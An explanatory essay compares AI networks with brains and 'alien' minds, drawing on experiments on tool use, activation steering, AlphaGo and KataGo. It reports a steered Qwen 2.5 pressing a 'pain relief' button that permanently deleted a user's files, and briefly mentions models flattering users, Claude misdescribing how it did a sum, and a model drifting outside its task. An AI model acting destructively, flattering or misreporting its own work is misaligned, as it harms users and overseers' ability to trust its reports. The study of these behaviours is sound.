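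An experiment by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik supports part of this view. They asked children and language models which of a few objects they would use to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most similar to a compass, but a teapot has a round base to trace. Children usually chose the teapot, and language models did so less reliably. The models seemed better at repeating what people already do with objects than at finding new uses for them.

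Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have done more than pass on existing knowledge. In September 2026, as Contrepoints notes, thousands of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A model that works for hours towards a goal is also less like a library. But models could be technologies and still be unpredictable, just as markets crash in ways that nobody intends.

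Berg takes nearly the opposite position, that a brain is the closest thing to a leading AI model. Both are large networks that learn representations and act on them. Berg argues that training such a network on the products of human minds creates an artificial psychology, whether or not anyone intends it.

In an interview in Nautilus' *Can AI “Feel” Pain?*, Berg describes research on 25 language models from five families. The researchers put the models in unpleasant situations, such as repeatedly telling them that their work was horrible, and found a direction in their activations that was distinct from those for fear and sadness. A user's report of a cut hand didn't activate it. When the researchers added this direction to Qwen 2.5's activations, the model pressed a "pain relief" button even when that meant permanently deleting a user's files.

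Berg says the study can't show whether the models feel anything. The study also doesn't show that they work like brains in general, because a model could learn from human writing that people who are insulted want it to stop. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasizes how much artificial networks leave out, including the brain's great variety of cells. Berg agrees that there are important differences.

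The two positions are more compatible than they sound. A brain may be the closest comparison to a trained network and still be a poor one. Crows also have brains, so being brain-like wouldn't make a network human-like. Berg's own opinion piece calls for a science of these "foreign minds", a phrase from the French summary.

### When being different is useful

If networks always did what an expert would do, they could never improve on experts. Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, applies this argument to the common practice of judging networks by how closely their activations match those of a brain. Becoming more human-like probably improves a network that is worse than people at a task, but the same standard may hold back a network that is already better than people.

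Cheung's main example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished professional players. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, and it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play this one. It played the move anyway because its search and its training by self-play favoured it, and it went on to win the game.

In the fourth game of the match, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also considered extremely unlikely. AlphaGo then made a series of bad moves and lost. A move that few people would play can reveal a good idea or expose a weakness, and it is hard to tell which from its strangeness alone.

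The difference is easy to settle in Go because every game ends with a score. Cheung recommends judging AI by whether it achieves goals we care about, such as inventions and cures, instead of by whether it thinks like us. This works well when people can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, but it is less reliable for deciding whether to trust a network in new conditions. For example, KataGo had an excellent record before anyone discovered that it couldn't defend a ring of stones.

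Cheung uses "misalignment" to describe a network's representations, not its values, so someone can welcome AlphaGo's move 37 and still want an AI to have human reasons for not hurting people.

### What each word leads people to expect

The word "alien" can mislead because it suggests a creature with its own plans, while some of the strangest behaviour has no plan behind it, such as a reply to a token whose embedding was never trained. The word also suggests a single species, but networks can differ from each other as much as from people. Networks do share some odd mistakes, as when two different ones identified the same wavy lines as a starfish, but the metamers that Feather and colleagues made for one network were mostly unrecognizable to others. Someone who expects only exotic failures may also miss ordinary ones that models share with people, such as flattery and self-serving reasoning.

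Calling a network "human-like" causes different mistakes. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The human brain doesn’t learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025) warns that people are tempted to hand over too much of their thinking to AI because it seems human. They may also judge a network by signs that are reliable in people. A person who can explain long addition can usually do it that way, but Claude described the method taught in school for a sum it had worked out differently. Most people remember a clear warning a few minutes later, but a reminder to stay within the task worked much less often on Claude Mythos 5 after only three more turns.
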